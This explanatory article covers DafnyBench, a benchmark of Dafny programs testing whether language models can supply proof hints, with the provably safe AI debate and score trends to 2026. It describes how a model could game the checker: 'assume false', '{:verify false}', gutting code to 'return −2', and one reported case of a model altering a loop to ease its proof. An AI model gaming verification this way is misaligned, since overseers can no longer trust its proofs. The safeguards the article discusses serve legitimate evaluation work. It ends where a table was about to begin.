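# DafnyBench: testing whether language models can prove programs correct

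## Before 2024: the proposal that AI systems should come with proofs

DafnyBench is a benchmark, published in June 2024, that measures how well language models can help prove computer programs correct. It consists of 782 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and one of the benchmark's authors, had argued nine months earlier that powerful AI systems should come with mathematical proofs of safety. That plan requires machines that can write many proofs about software cheaply, and in 2023 nobody had a large test of how close language models were to doing so.

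Programmers mostly check their work by testing, which means running a program on some inputs and checking the results. Testing can miss errors that appear only on inputs nobody tried. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) cites a security flaw in Bash, a command program built into the Unix operating system, that went undiscovered for 25 years. The alternative is formal verification, which means proving, by mathematics that a machine checks, that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must do, made up of preconditions, which are what the program may assume about its inputs, and postconditions, which are what it must guarantee about its results. The obstacle is the labour involved, as *DafnyBench* estimates that proving a program correct often takes people over ten times the effort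 of writing it.

### How a proof about a program works

An appendix to the DafnyBench paper contains a small example, a binary search. The program looks for a number x in an array a, which is a row of integers with positions counted from 0, already in ascending order. It inspects the middle element, discards the half where x cannot be, and repeats. With shorter variable names and some labels added, it looks like this:

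```
method BinarySearch(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (r: int)
  requires sorted(a)
  ensures 0 <= r < a.Length ==> a[r] == x                          // "found"
  ensures r == -1 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != x  // "absent"
{
  var lo, hi := 0, a.Length - 1;
  while lo <= hi
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi + 1 <= a.Length                        // "range"
    invariant x !in a[..lo] && x !in a[hi + 1..]                   // "ruled out"
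  {
    var m := (lo + hi) / 2;
    if a[m] < x { lo := m + 1; }
    else if a[m] > x { hi := m - 1; }
    else { return m; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, and the two "ensures" lines are the postconditions. The arrow means "if … then". The "found" clause means that if the result r is a valid position in the array, then x is at that position. The "absent" clause means that if r is −1, then x is nowhere in the array.

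When the program searches the array 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 for 9, lo starts at 0 and hi at 4. The program reads 8 at position 2 and moves lo up to 3. It then reads 11 at position 3 and moves hi down to 2. Because lo is now greater than hi, the loop stops and the program returns −1.

The two lines marked "invariant" don't affect that run. They are loop invariants, statements that hold before a loop starts and after every pass through it, and they are there only for the proof. The "range" invariant is that lo and hi are within the array or at most one step outside it. The "ruled out" invariant, that x is not in the part of the array before lo or the part after hi, is the main idea of the algorithm.

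Both hold at the start, when lo is 0 and hi is the last position, because the parts before lo and after hi are empty. Suppose they hold at the beginning of some pass. Since lo is at most hi, the midpoint m lies between them, so a[m] exists. If a[m] is smaller than x, so is everything before it, because the array is sorted. The program can therefore move lo to m + 1 without discarding x, and lo is still at most hi + 1. The case where a[m] is larger is symmetric. If a[m] equals x, the program returns m and the "found" clause holds.

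The loop ends when lo exceeds hi. The "range" invariant limits lo to at most hi + 1, so lo must be exactly hi + 1. The part before lo and the part after hi then cover the whole array. By the "ruled out" invariant, x is in neither part, so −1 is the right answer and the "absent" clause holds.

Dafny turns these arguments into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, an automatic theorem prover for formulas about numbers, arrays and the like. For each formula the solver searches for a counterexample: values that satisfy everything the program may assume at that point and break what it has to show. If no such values can exist, the step holds for arrays of every length at once. (Sometimes the solver finds neither a proof nor a counterexample and just keeps running. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), an essay by an advocate of these methods, complains that this gives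 the user no hint of what went wrong.)

The solver needs the invariants because it cannot follow the loop pass by pass. The number of passes depends on the length of the array, which has no limit. Dafny therefore treats each pass as starting from arbitrary values of lo and hi, restricted by little more than the invariants and the loop condition. Without the invariants, a pass could start with lo = −7 and hi = −5, and the program would then read a[−6], which does not exist. The loop could also end with lo = 5 and hi = 0 while x is at position 3. The real program never reaches these states, but nothing the solver is given rules them out. Loughridge and colleagues also show this version failing. Dafny reports an index out of range and a postcondition that it cannot prove at the line returning −1. The program is still correct, but the proof is missing. DafnyBench's task is to put such lines back.

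The specification in this example also has a gap, which matters more for AI safety than the invariants do. A program whose entire body is "return −2" meets it too. The "found" clause applies only if r is a valid position, and the "absent" clause applies only if r is −1. Since −2 is neither, both conditions are false, and in logic a conditional with a false condition counts as true. Dafny could therefore certify the program correct, although it never reads the array and needs no invariants. Adding the postcondition −1 <= r < a.Length would fix this, and the real binary search satisfies it. But somebody has to notice that it is missing, because a proof shows only that the program meets the specification as written.

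### Hard to find, cheap to check

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a safety strategy based on the fact that proofs are easier to check than to find. Finding a proof means searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length, while checking one is quick and takes only a small program. For example, about 300 lines of Python can check any proof written in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. An AI system that nobody trusts or understands can therefore supply a program along with a proof that the program meets its specification, and people need to trust only the specification and the checker. Software delivered this way is called proof-carrying code, an idea the paper takes from George Necula's 1998 thesis.

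They divide the making of such code into four steps:

1. Find the algorithm, or whatever other knowledge the task needs.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code to meet it.
4. Prove that the code does meet it.

They argue that machine learning had already overtaken people at finding the algorithm for many tasks, but the result was inside a neural network that nobody could read. In their view, people should still write the specification, with AI help to make sure that nothing is left out. The hard parts were writing the code and proving it correct. People had done both for an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, but with enormous effort. The paper cites Dafny as a great example of a partly automated tool, whose users still have to supply loop invariants and similar hints.

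Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over the proving soon, based on its progress in mathematics. In 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of a set of Metamath theorems, and in 2022 a system from Meta reached 82.6%. Tegmark and Omohundro also expected language models to break proofs into pieces, which greatly reduces the work when the search is exponential. Two searches of size 2ⁿ take far less computation than one of size 2²ⁿ. Good programmers already have an informal argument for why each part of their code works, and these arguments often supply the pieces.

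The deployed systems would mostly be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which the paper calls far too messy inside for easy verification. Neural networks would do the learning. Then either a language model would write code for the task, or a second AI would study the trained network, extract what it had learned, and turn that into code. (The study of what goes on inside a network is called mechanistic interpretability.) Tegmark and Omohundro argue that little would be lost, because the strength of neural networks is in learning, not execution. Hardware built for the purpose would run only code that came with a valid proof.

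They go further and call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They reason that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find that way. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one is not evidence of danger. A proof also covers only the property that somebody wrote down, which, as with the binary search, may not be the one they wanted.

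Tegmark (2023) described a small demonstration in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published that December. He and Ziming Liu trained a small recurrent neural network, which reads its input one step at a time, to add binary numbers. An automated procedure then analyzed the network and wrote out its algorithm as Python code. They converted the code to Dafny and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those the network had never seen in training. This shows that it is possible to go from a black box to a proof for at least one task, but addition is about the easiest task one could choose, since the algorithm is already well known and the specification fits on a line. The proof also covers only the extracted program, so it is sufficient only if that program can replace the network.

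### Harm, and models of the world

In May 2024, a larger group that included both Tegmark and Omohundro set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). It requires three components: a safety specification, a verifier, and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The world model is needed because the harms people fear from AI happen outside the computer. A specification for binary search can be written in terms of arrays and positions, but one for "never injures anyone" needs some account of which outputs lead to injuries.

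The paper acknowledges that such a specification is hard to write. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could specify a measurable stand-in for harm instead, but even one that works well in ordinary use may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. This is the "return −2" problem again, with a much more capable system and a much vaguer specification.

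Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) concentrates on the world model. Its best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified properties of the landing software, but their guarantee covered only bugs in the code, not the landing itself or even a faulty transistor in the computer that ran the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of it.

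Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro had described DNA synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson replies that proving an arbitrary new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. The state of the art in 2022 was a simulation of 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a flawless proof about a DNA synthesiser would not establish that the physical machine matches the one the proof describes.

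A reader replying under the essay thought it attacked a more ambitious claim than it needed to. A synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens would be useful, and nobody has to simulate a human body to build one. That seems right, but this guarantee is much weaker than the one Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. They used the phrase "safe for humans" for what an AI that designs molecules should have to prove. Proving that software refuses the sequences on a list doesn't establish that, because safety also depends on facts about the world outside the software.

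Hatfield-Dodds likes the tools and maintains Hypothesis, a widely used program for testing software. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he makes the world-model objection more bluntly, saying that the problem has only moved because someone must now show that the model matches reality. He also argues that even a small language model is far too large for verification tools to handle, and that explicit software will not keep up with machine learning in the areas where machine learning does best. This challenges a central assumption of the 2023 plan, that readable code can replace the network with little loss of performance. The replacement works for addition, but nobody has shown that it would preserve the abilities of a modern language model.

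### The replies

Some of the disagreement is about what "guarantee" means. Dickson took the proposal to promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe answered that the framework requires a quantifiable bound on the risk, and the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues supports this with a simple case. If a system provably meets its specification within the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the system meets the specification in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. The value of ε is also an estimate about the world and can't be obtained by proof.

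The same paper argues that the complaint about world models applies to every safety method, since all of them rest on assumptions about reality, and this one at least writes them down. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, adds that a model need not be exact as long as it never excludes what actually happens. For example, a model can correctly put an upper limit of 50 degrees on the temperature without giving the exact temperature or using complete data on where the system started. Monitors can then watch the running system and switch it to a more cautious mode if reality departs from the model.

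This works well for temperatures, but a model loose enough to be surely true may be too loose to prove anything useful. For example, a model that allows every outcome is never wrong, but it can't rule anything out. A commenter under Ammann's post called it "risible" to think that useful models of this kind are feasible for the cases that matter, and added that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. The objection to monitoring is unfair, because the guarantee holds only under a condition, which the monitor checks. Refuting the objection about feasibility would take an example, and Ammann's argument relies on future AI tools that would make the modelling much easier.

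In *Provably Safe AI*, a list of projects to advance the agenda, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) suggested designing a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that no verified design, with at least three locks built to it, would exist by the end of 2026. The supporter later put the chance of such a lock arriving in time below 10%, since no relevant project had started.

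The reply that has held up best was already in the 2023 paper. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the objection that it is premature to work on proofs before anyone can formalise "don't harm humans". They answer that there is much to gain from things that are easy to specify, and they list computer security first. If outsiders cannot break into computers, they cannot steal a powerful AI system or turn it against its owners. Computer security largely concerns software, so the gap between model and reality is much smaller, and the critics mostly agree that the work is worth doing. Dickson wants more verified code in power plants and water systems. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work.

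Claims that a property is "easy to specify" still deserve some suspicion. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. But a commenter under Goldhaber and Omohundro's list, who had worked on provable security in cryptography, recalled that the field took decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler.

By 2025 some advocates had settled on the narrower claim. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* notes that a system can fail because its code doesn't meet the specification or because the specification doesn't capture what people needed. Proofs prevent only the first kind of failure. They also leave side channels open, such as secrets that leak through the timing of a computation. The essay therefore treats verified software as one layer of defence among several, and dismisses attempts to prove things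 about neural networks themselves. It still supports verification for hardening ordinary infrastructure, and for a protocol under which an AI may act only through code that it has proved correct against a specification written by people.

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) restates almost unchanged the division of labour from 2023, in which a person checks the short, readable part of an argument and a machine checks the long, mechanical part. The person's part is small but not trivial, since the postconditions of the binary search are also short and readable, yet they fail to rule out −2. Most of the machine's part had yet to be developed in 2023. Among the challenge problems at the end of their paper, Tegmark and Omohundro asked for a large database of correct programs with their specifications and proofs, of the kind that had already helped AI systems learn to prove theorems.

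## June 2024: how DafnyBench was built and what the first models scored

DafnyBench supplied part of the database that Tegmark and Omohundro had asked for. The June 2024 preprint, by Loughridge and colleagues, discusses ordinary software and does not present the benchmark as work on AI safety. They note that bugs had destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket, yet few programmers verified their code, partly because the tools are hard to learn. They expected AI to bring the cost of verification close to zero, so that proving a program correct could become a routine last step of compiling it.

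Loughridge and colleagues published the journal version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Its abstract doesn't mention AI safety either, and it reports the same best score. The only change from the preprint's abstract is that proof "hints" are now called "annotations". Tegmark made the connection to safety in a talk in November 2025, where he cited the later rise in DafnyBench scores as progress towards replacing powerful neural networks with verified code.

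Estimates of the effort needed for verification depend on what is measured. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) describes ten programs whose specifications and proofs took up only 1.14 times as much text as the ordinary code and tests. That is far from the tenfold effort in the DafnyBench preprint, but text is a poor measure of effort, because a proof hint is usually short and most of the labour goes into finding it. The same study found that writing auxiliary proof code could take a lot of work, and how much was hard to predict. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* that two of them spent about 220 hours writing 50 verified Dafny programs, or more than four hours per program. These were exercises that a beginner in Python should manage, and the two had the Python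 solutions in front of them.

### Two small predecessors

AI systems had improved quickly at proving mathematical theorems, which Loughridge and colleagues credit to collections totaling over 100,000 theorems. For proofs about programs, they knew of only two comparable collections, Clover and dafny-synthesis, which by their count held 219 programs in total. Some of the people who made these collections also worked on DafnyBench.

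For *Clover* (2023), Sun, Sheng and colleagues wrote 60 textbook programs by hand (the DafnyBench preprint counts 66) to test a checker. Each program is a single method, Dafny's name for a block of code that runs, with a specification and an English description. The checker decides whether these three parts agree, and a program has to pass all six of its checks. In one, Dafny has to prove that the code meets the specification. In each of the other five, GPT-4 rebuilds one of the parts from another, and the checker compares the result with the original.

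This method is meant to solve the "return −2" problem from the binary search. For each of their 60 programs, Sun and colleagues made a version with a weaker specification that the code still met. Dafny alone accepts all 60 of these versions. When GPT-4 wrote new code from the weakened specification, comparing it with the original code exposed only 26 of them in a single run, perhaps because GPT-4 guessed what the program was supposed to do. But when GPT-4 wrote a new specification from the English description, Dafny could check whether it was logically equivalent to the weakened one, and this exposed all 60. The full checker rejected every incorrect version they tried, but it also rejected 15 of the 60 correct programs, or 8 if each check got ten tries. So the method works on small programs if they come with an accurate English description.

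Misu and colleagues spent 220 hours starting the other collection, dafny-synthesis. People wrote 50 of its 153 programs, and GPT-4 produced the other 103 from English descriptions, with similar solved problems in the prompt, although the DafnyBench preprint describes all 153 as translations by GPT-4. When Misu and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the description, it produced programs that verified for 104 of 178 problems within five tries, but 48 of those programs had no postconditions, so the verifier had no specified result to check.

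Even the handwritten part contains mistakes. Sun and colleagues ran their checker on the 33 of those 50 programs it could handle and found six that were incorrect, though all six had passed the Dafny verifier. In five, the description and the precondition contradicted each other, and in the sixth the postconditions were too weak.

Loughridge and colleagues wanted harder programs as well as more of them. Some of Clover's specifications simply repeat the code. For example, one program computes x times 3, and its postcondition is that the result equals 3 times x. A collection written largely by GPT-4 may also leave out whatever is hard for GPT-4. The team therefore used programs that people had written and verified for their own purposes.

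### From 15,000 files to 782 programs

They downloaded every public Dafny file on GitHub from before the end of 2023, about 15,000 in all. Many were copies of one another, so the next step was to remove near-duplicates. One way to measure how similar two files are is to cut each into all its runs of n adjacent symbols. If A and B are the resulting sets, their Jaccard similarity is the number of runs that occur in both files divided by the number that occur in either:

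J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Computing this for every pair of files would take too long, so DafnyBench used a shortcut called minhash. A hash function turns each run into an effectively random number, and the algorithm keeps only the smallest number for each file. Two files have the same smallest number with probability J, because the smallest number across both files is equally likely to come from any run in A ∪ B, and the two files agree only if that run is in both. Repeating this with 250 different hash functions gives each file a short fingerprint.

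About 5,000 files remained. It is unclear how similar two files could be without one being removed. A comment in the preprint's pseudocode suggests that the algorithm compared all 250 numbers as one block, so every number had to match. In that case, two files with a similarity of 0.99 would count as duplicates with probability 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%, and the benchmark could still contain several slightly different answers to the same exercise. Many of the source repositories do look like coursework, with names such as "dafny-exercises" and "Formal-Methods-Project", though a few, like "paxos_proof", concern harder problems about how groups of computers reach agreement.

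Next, Loughridge and colleagues ran the Dafny verifier on each remaining file and discarded those that failed, along with files from Clover's own repository. This left 1,112 files. Of these, 374 had no postconditions, so they specified nothing about their results, and 459 had no invariants or assertions, so there was nothing for a model to restore. (An assertion is a statement that Dafny must prove at one point in a program and can use from then on, like an intermediate step in a written proof.) The team removed both groups, which overlapped by 277 files, and kept 556.

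They also added 62 programs from Clover and 164 from dafny-synthesis, for a total of 782 programs with about 53,000 lines of code. The figure of 164 is puzzling, since Misu and colleagues count only 153.

| Source | Programs | Verify with no hints | Need hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 556 | 113 (20%) | 443 |
| Clover | 62 | 23 (37%) | 39 |
| dafny-synthesis | 164 | 72 (44%) | 92 |
| Total | 782 | 208 (27%) | 574 |

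Dafny can prove more than a quarter of the programs correct without the hints their programmers wrote. These programs are less common in the GitHub part, which supplies over three quarters of the programs that need hints.

The proportion of programs that verify without hints depends heavily on which files are included. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), a post on the Dafny blog, describes an experiment with 1,326 programs that it also calls DafnyBench. The experimenters set aside 326 for testing and removed the hints, and only 83 of them failed to verify. A tool that did nothing would score about 75% on a set like that.

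The average program has about 1,900 characters, including about 260 characters of hints. The longest program has almost 29,000. On average, a program contains two methods, one function (a mathematical definition that the proof can use) and between one and two lemmas, which are separate facts with their own proofs. This makes the programs more complex than Clover's, but most are still small.

### The task and how to cheat at it

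To make a task, Loughridge and colleagues deleted every assertion and invariant from a program and left everything else. The model had to return the whole program with enough of these hints for Dafny to verify it. They did not mark where the hints had been, because a programmer who needs help with a proof wouldn't have such marks either. In one of their examples, a program steps through an array until it finds an element with some property. The model has to work out that the loop needs two invariants: the current position is not past the end of the array, and no earlier element has the property.

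The model's hints need not match the original ones. An answer counts as a success if it meets three conditions:

1. Dafny verifies the program.
2. All the preconditions and postconditions are still there.
3. The program contains neither "assume false" nor "{:verify false}".

The last condition is necessary because Dafny lets programmers switch off parts of the checking, which is useful while a proof is unfinished. The command "assume false" makes Dafny accept a false statement as true. Anything follows from a falsehood, so Dafny can then "prove" every postcondition. The marker "{:verify false}" makes Dafny skip a method entirely. Loughridge and colleagues tried both on the binary search with its invariants missing, and each time Dafny reported no errors, just as it does for a real proof. The benchmark therefore has to look for these commands separately.

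A model could still cheat under the conditions as the preprint states them. They protect the specification but not the code, although the prompt tells the model never to change the lines it receives. The binary search is one of the benchmark's programs, and replacing its entire body with "return −2" would meet all three conditions. A model could also assume some convenient fact other than "false". The preprint doesn't report any model doing either, and a stricter comparison with the original code would prevent the first.

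### What the models scored

Loughridge and colleagues tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o), Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and CodeLlama-7b-Instruct, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. Each model had up to ten attempts at every program and received Dafny's error message after each failure. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to a low 0.3. They used nearly the same prompt for every model, but had to tell Claude more firmly to return only code, because its explanations stopped the programs from compiling.

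They also limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because one of the models could not produce more. The model has to return the complete program, and a token of code is typically three or four characters, so the longest programs would not have fitted and no model could have solved them, however good it was at proofs. This affects only programs several times longer than average.

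Because Dafny verifies some programs unaided, the raw scores flatter the models. One can estimate how they did on the programs that need hints by subtracting this baseline:

adjusted score = (score − 26.9) / (100 − 26.9)

The 26.9% figure for Dafny with no model comes from the preprint. It corresponds to 210 programs, two more than the sum of the counts by source.

| Model | Programs solved | Adjusted score |
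|---|---|---|
| No model | 26.9% | 0% |
| CodeLlama-7b-Instruct | 28.0% ± 1.6 | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% ± 1.8 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% ± 1.8 | 44% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.8% ± 1.8 | 45% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% ± 1.7 | 56% |

The adjustment assumes that a model also solves every program that verifies unaided, but a model can break a working program by adding a syntax error or a false invariant. If that happened, the model solved more of the difficult programs than the formula implies, so the adjusted scores are minimums. For example, if Claude 3 Opus broke ten of the easy programs, its score on the rest would be about 58% instead of 56%. A good model probably breaks few, since it gets ten attempts at each.

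The best model of early 2024 could therefore supply working hints for a little over half of the programs that needed them, while CodeLlama could do so for almost none. Almost all of CodeLlama's raw score of 28% came from programs that Dafny could verify without hints. Loughridge and colleagues observed that CodeLlama sometimes copied out such a program with small changes, but failed when Dafny needed hints.

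The margins in the table match the standard error for a yes-or-no result on 782 programs, √(p(1 − p)/782), where p is the share solved. The half-point gap between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o is about four programs, which is within those margins. Claude's eight-point lead is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of programs.

The preprint estimates that repeating the experiment with Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4o would cost at most $300, or under 40 cents per program. Comparing that with four hours of expert work is not quite fair, because Misu and colleagues also had to write the programs and specifications. Still, even a tool that fails on almost half the hard cases is worth trying at that price, because Dafny automatically rejects its failures.

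### Retries, length and hints

The best models solved about 54% of the programs on the first attempt, and their scores levelled off near 65% after about five attempts. Adjusted for the baseline, these scores are roughly 37% and 52%. Loughridge and colleagues suggest that the models were bad at using Dafny's error messages, or that the task was too hard for them.

We can't tell which from the flattening, because the easier programs drop out after the first attempts, leaving harder ones for later, so gains would shrink even for a model that used the messages well. Some of the gain could also come from simply trying again. Misu and colleagues measured the effect of repeated tries on their own task, counting a problem as solved if any try succeeded. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 48% of problems with one try, 59% with three and 64% with five, a curve of much the same shape.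 The preprint doesn't include a DafnyBench run with the same number of attempts and no error messages, which would be needed to measure what the messages contribute.

Success also fell as programs got longer and as the amount of hint text in the original increased. This is to be expected, since a longer program has more to prove and more parts that depend on each other. But the two measures are hard to separate, because longer programs tend to need more hints. Dafny also verifies some programs without any hints. If these are mostly short programs that had few hints originally, then part of the decline is due to Dafny needing help more often on the other programs, rather than to the models giving worse help.

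The decline matters for the larger plan because real software is much bigger than these programs. Misu and colleagues cite the proof of the seL4 kernel, which took a group of experts eleven person-years and was a far larger task than having a model find two invariants for a linear search.

### What the task leaves out

DafnyBench gives the model a program that somebody has already proved correct, so the model doesn't have to write the code or find and fix bugs in it. A proof is also certain to exist, which a programmer can't assume about a new program. The program keeps its lemmas too, and deciding which lemmas to state can be a large part of the work in a long proof.

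Each program fits in a single file and uses no outside libraries. Loughridge and colleagues recommend programs spread over several files as a natural extension. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that used the benchmark to track later models, states that it does not fully test proofs within whole code repositories, the repair of faulty specifications, or work across several programming languages.

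The model doesn't write the specification either, and Loughridge and colleagues regard this as a serious limitation. They call translating an English description into a formal specification demanding and crucial, and they propose a way to measure how well a model does it. Each program would come with examples of right and wrong results, and a model would earn credit if its specification allowed the right ones and excluded the wrong ones. In the binary search, one wrong result would be −2 for a number that is in the array. The published specification allows that result, so it would fail this test. They acknowledge that the difficulty is making sure the examples cover everything the description means.

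## 2024 to 2026: how scores rose above 90% and what the rise shows

The best published score for a single system on DafnyBench rose from 68% in June 2024 to 92.7% in June 2026. Much of the rise came from better models, and the rest from better software around them, which checks an answer, reports any errors to the model and prompts it to try again.

### The 2024 test with newer models

The cleanest comparison with the 2024 results comes from *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025), which repeated the original experiment with the same prompts, scoring rules and limit of ten attempts. Tegmark co-wrote both papers. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89.2% of the 782 programs. Adjusted for programs that Dafny verifies unaided, its score was about 85%, up from 56% for Claude 3 Opus.

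Bursuc and colleagues doubled the limit on answer length to 8,196 tokens because newer models reason at length before they answer. A model that still exceeded the limit could retry three times before the attempt counted as a failure. They blame the limit for GPT-5's low score of 72.0%, so the score is a poor measure of how well GPT-5 wrote proofs.

Claude Sonnet 4 (85.2%) and Grok Code (82.1%) also ran on the full set. The other models ran on random samples, because the researchers couldn't get answers for every program. GLM-4.5 scored 81.6% on 278 programs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.3% on 437. Scores from samples this size have a standard error of about two points, so small differences between these models could be due to chance.

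The paper's abstract describes the progress as "from 68% to 96%", but the two figures measure different things. The first is the score of one model, and the second (96.8% in the full results) is the share of programs that at least one of seven models solved. With ten attempts per model, a program could get up to 70 attempts. Comparing single models, the rise is from 68% to 89%. Still, a combined score means more here than on most benchmarks, because Dafny accepts correct proofs and rejects the others. Someone could run all seven models, at several times the cost of running one, and wouldn't have to guess which answer was right.

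### Small models

Poesia, Loughridge and Amin (2024), in *dafny-annotator*, tried to improve the results of models small enough to run on one machine. Their tool asks the model for individual proof hints, but not where to put them. It tries each hint everywhere Dafny's grammar allows, keeps the first one that Dafny can prove, and repeats this for up to five rounds. With Llama 3.1 8B, the tool solved 15.7% of the test programs. After training on human-written Dafny programs and on 699 that GPT-4o had generated for $10, the same model solved 50.6%.

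The 50.6% that later papers list beside the 68% from 2024 comes from only 83 programs. Poesia and colleagues took these from the 326-program test set described on the Dafny blog, leaving out every program that Dafny could prove without hints. The closest counterpart is therefore Claude 3 Opus's adjusted score of 56%, though the comparison is loose because the programs differ.

In *ATLAS*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, on all 782 DafnyBench programs. They used language models to turn programming-contest problems into 2,751 verified Dafny programs, then trained Qwen on these programs and on the failed attempts to produce them. Its score rose from 32.4% to 56.9%, although the training data included nothing from DafnyBench.

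### DafnyPro: check, prune, advise

In January 2026, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, raised the score of an older model without retraining it. Their system makes up to ten attempts at each program, and each attempt goes as follows:

1. The model writes out the whole program with proof hints added.
2. A checker uses Dafny's own parser to strip the hints out again, and rejects the attempt if the remaining code differs from the original.
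3. Dafny tries to verify the program.
4. If some invariants fail, a pruner deletes them and runs Dafny again.
5. If the proof still fails, the system restores the deleted invariants, picks out relevant advice from a list of eight general proof strategies, and shows the model this advice along with all its earlier attempts.

The second step closes the loophole in the 2024 rules that would let a model replace the binary search with "return −2". Banerjee and colleagues show a model actually changing a loop's starting value from a + 1 to a, which made the loop's invariant easier to prove.

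Pruning helps when a model writes more annotations than the proof needs. Suppose it supplies both invariants of the binary search and adds a third, lo < a.Length. The third fails if x is larger than everything in the array, because lo then ends up equal to a.Length. Dafny rejects the program, although the first two invariants are sufficient. The pruner deletes the third invariant, whereas a model given only the error message may try several times to fix it.

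The eight strategies address general gaps in what Dafny can prove automatically. For example, a loop might count how often a value occurs in the first i elements of an array, which Dafny writes as a[..i]. When the loop ends, i equals the array's length, so the invariant is about a[..a.Length], while the postcondition is about the whole array, a[..]. The two are clearly the same, but Dafny may not use this equality until the program contains the line "assert a[..] == a[..a.Length]".

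With all of this, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 86.2% of DafnyBench. The strategies contributed 10.0 points, so without them the score would be 76.2%. Pruning added another 3.2 points. Repairing the benchmark, in which 70 of the 782 programs did not compile, added a further 3.6. The script that deleted the original hints had removed only the first line of some multi-line invariants, and the remaining lines were not valid Dafny. To solve such a program, a model had to delete those lines, despite instructions to leave the given lines alone. The defect also makes the 26.9% baseline slightly suspect, since a program that doesn't compile can't verify even if it needs no hints.

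Without the three improvements, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored about 69%, close to Claude 3 Opus's score in 2024, so nearly all the gain in this case came from the software around the model.

### AxDafny: review and remember

The 92.7% score comes from *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Axiomatic AI. Their system has a proposer, a reviewer and a memory. The proposer is a language model that returns the complete program with hints added. The reviewer first checks that every original precondition and postcondition is still present, and searches for commands that switch off checking. Its list of these commands is longer than the 2024 list and covers every use of "assume", not just "assume false". Dafny then tries to verify the program. If a proof fails, Dafny reports the line and can sometimes supply a counterexample. Finally, a second language model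 looks for tricks that the fixed rules miss, such as rewriting a definition so that it is always true.

If the attempt fails at any stage, the proposer gets back its full last attempt, with its reasoning and the errors. It also gets a page of notes on all the earlier attempts, which a language model rewrites after each round to add new lessons while keeping the old ones. The notes help avoid a problem with simple retry loops, where a model may repeat a mistake it made several attempts ago. AxDafny has no list of Dafny strategies, so a model has to discover facts like the one about a[..] from the errors.

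The system verified 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%) with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the proposer. GPT-5.5 reached 88.9% at its medium reasoning setting and 85.3% at its low setting.

Breen and colleagues report that AxDafny beat the strongest earlier result by 6.5 points, but they compare it with DafnyPro's 86.2% and omit the 89.2% that Claude Opus 4.1 had scored nine months earlier with the plain 2024 loop. AxDafny's lead over that score is 3.5 points, or about 27 programs. AxDafny also used a newer model and allowed 20 attempts instead of ten, so the advantage of its method over a plain loop is unknown. Measuring it would require running Gemini 3.1 Pro with both methods.

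AxDafny and DafnyPro also check for changes to the code differently. AxDafny relies on a language model to notice them, while DafnyPro compares the code exactly. Scores collected on Wizwand's page *Dafny Program Verification on DafnyBench (test)* give a rough idea of how much allowing changes matters. The page lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 71.1% when changes are allowed and 68.7% when they are not. It also lists *SEVerA* (2026) at 89.1% with changes forbidden. SEVerA wraps each call to a model in a filter, which discards answers that break a stated rule and falls back on a program already proved to obey it.

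*SkillForge* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.6% on 178 tasks, 86 of them adapted from DafnyBench. Its system writes each program from an English description, so this is not a DafnyBench score.

### Better at repair

The largest change since 2024 is in how often models fix a failed first attempt. The last column of this table gives the share of first-attempt failures that each model later fixed, calculated from the scores in the two columns before it.

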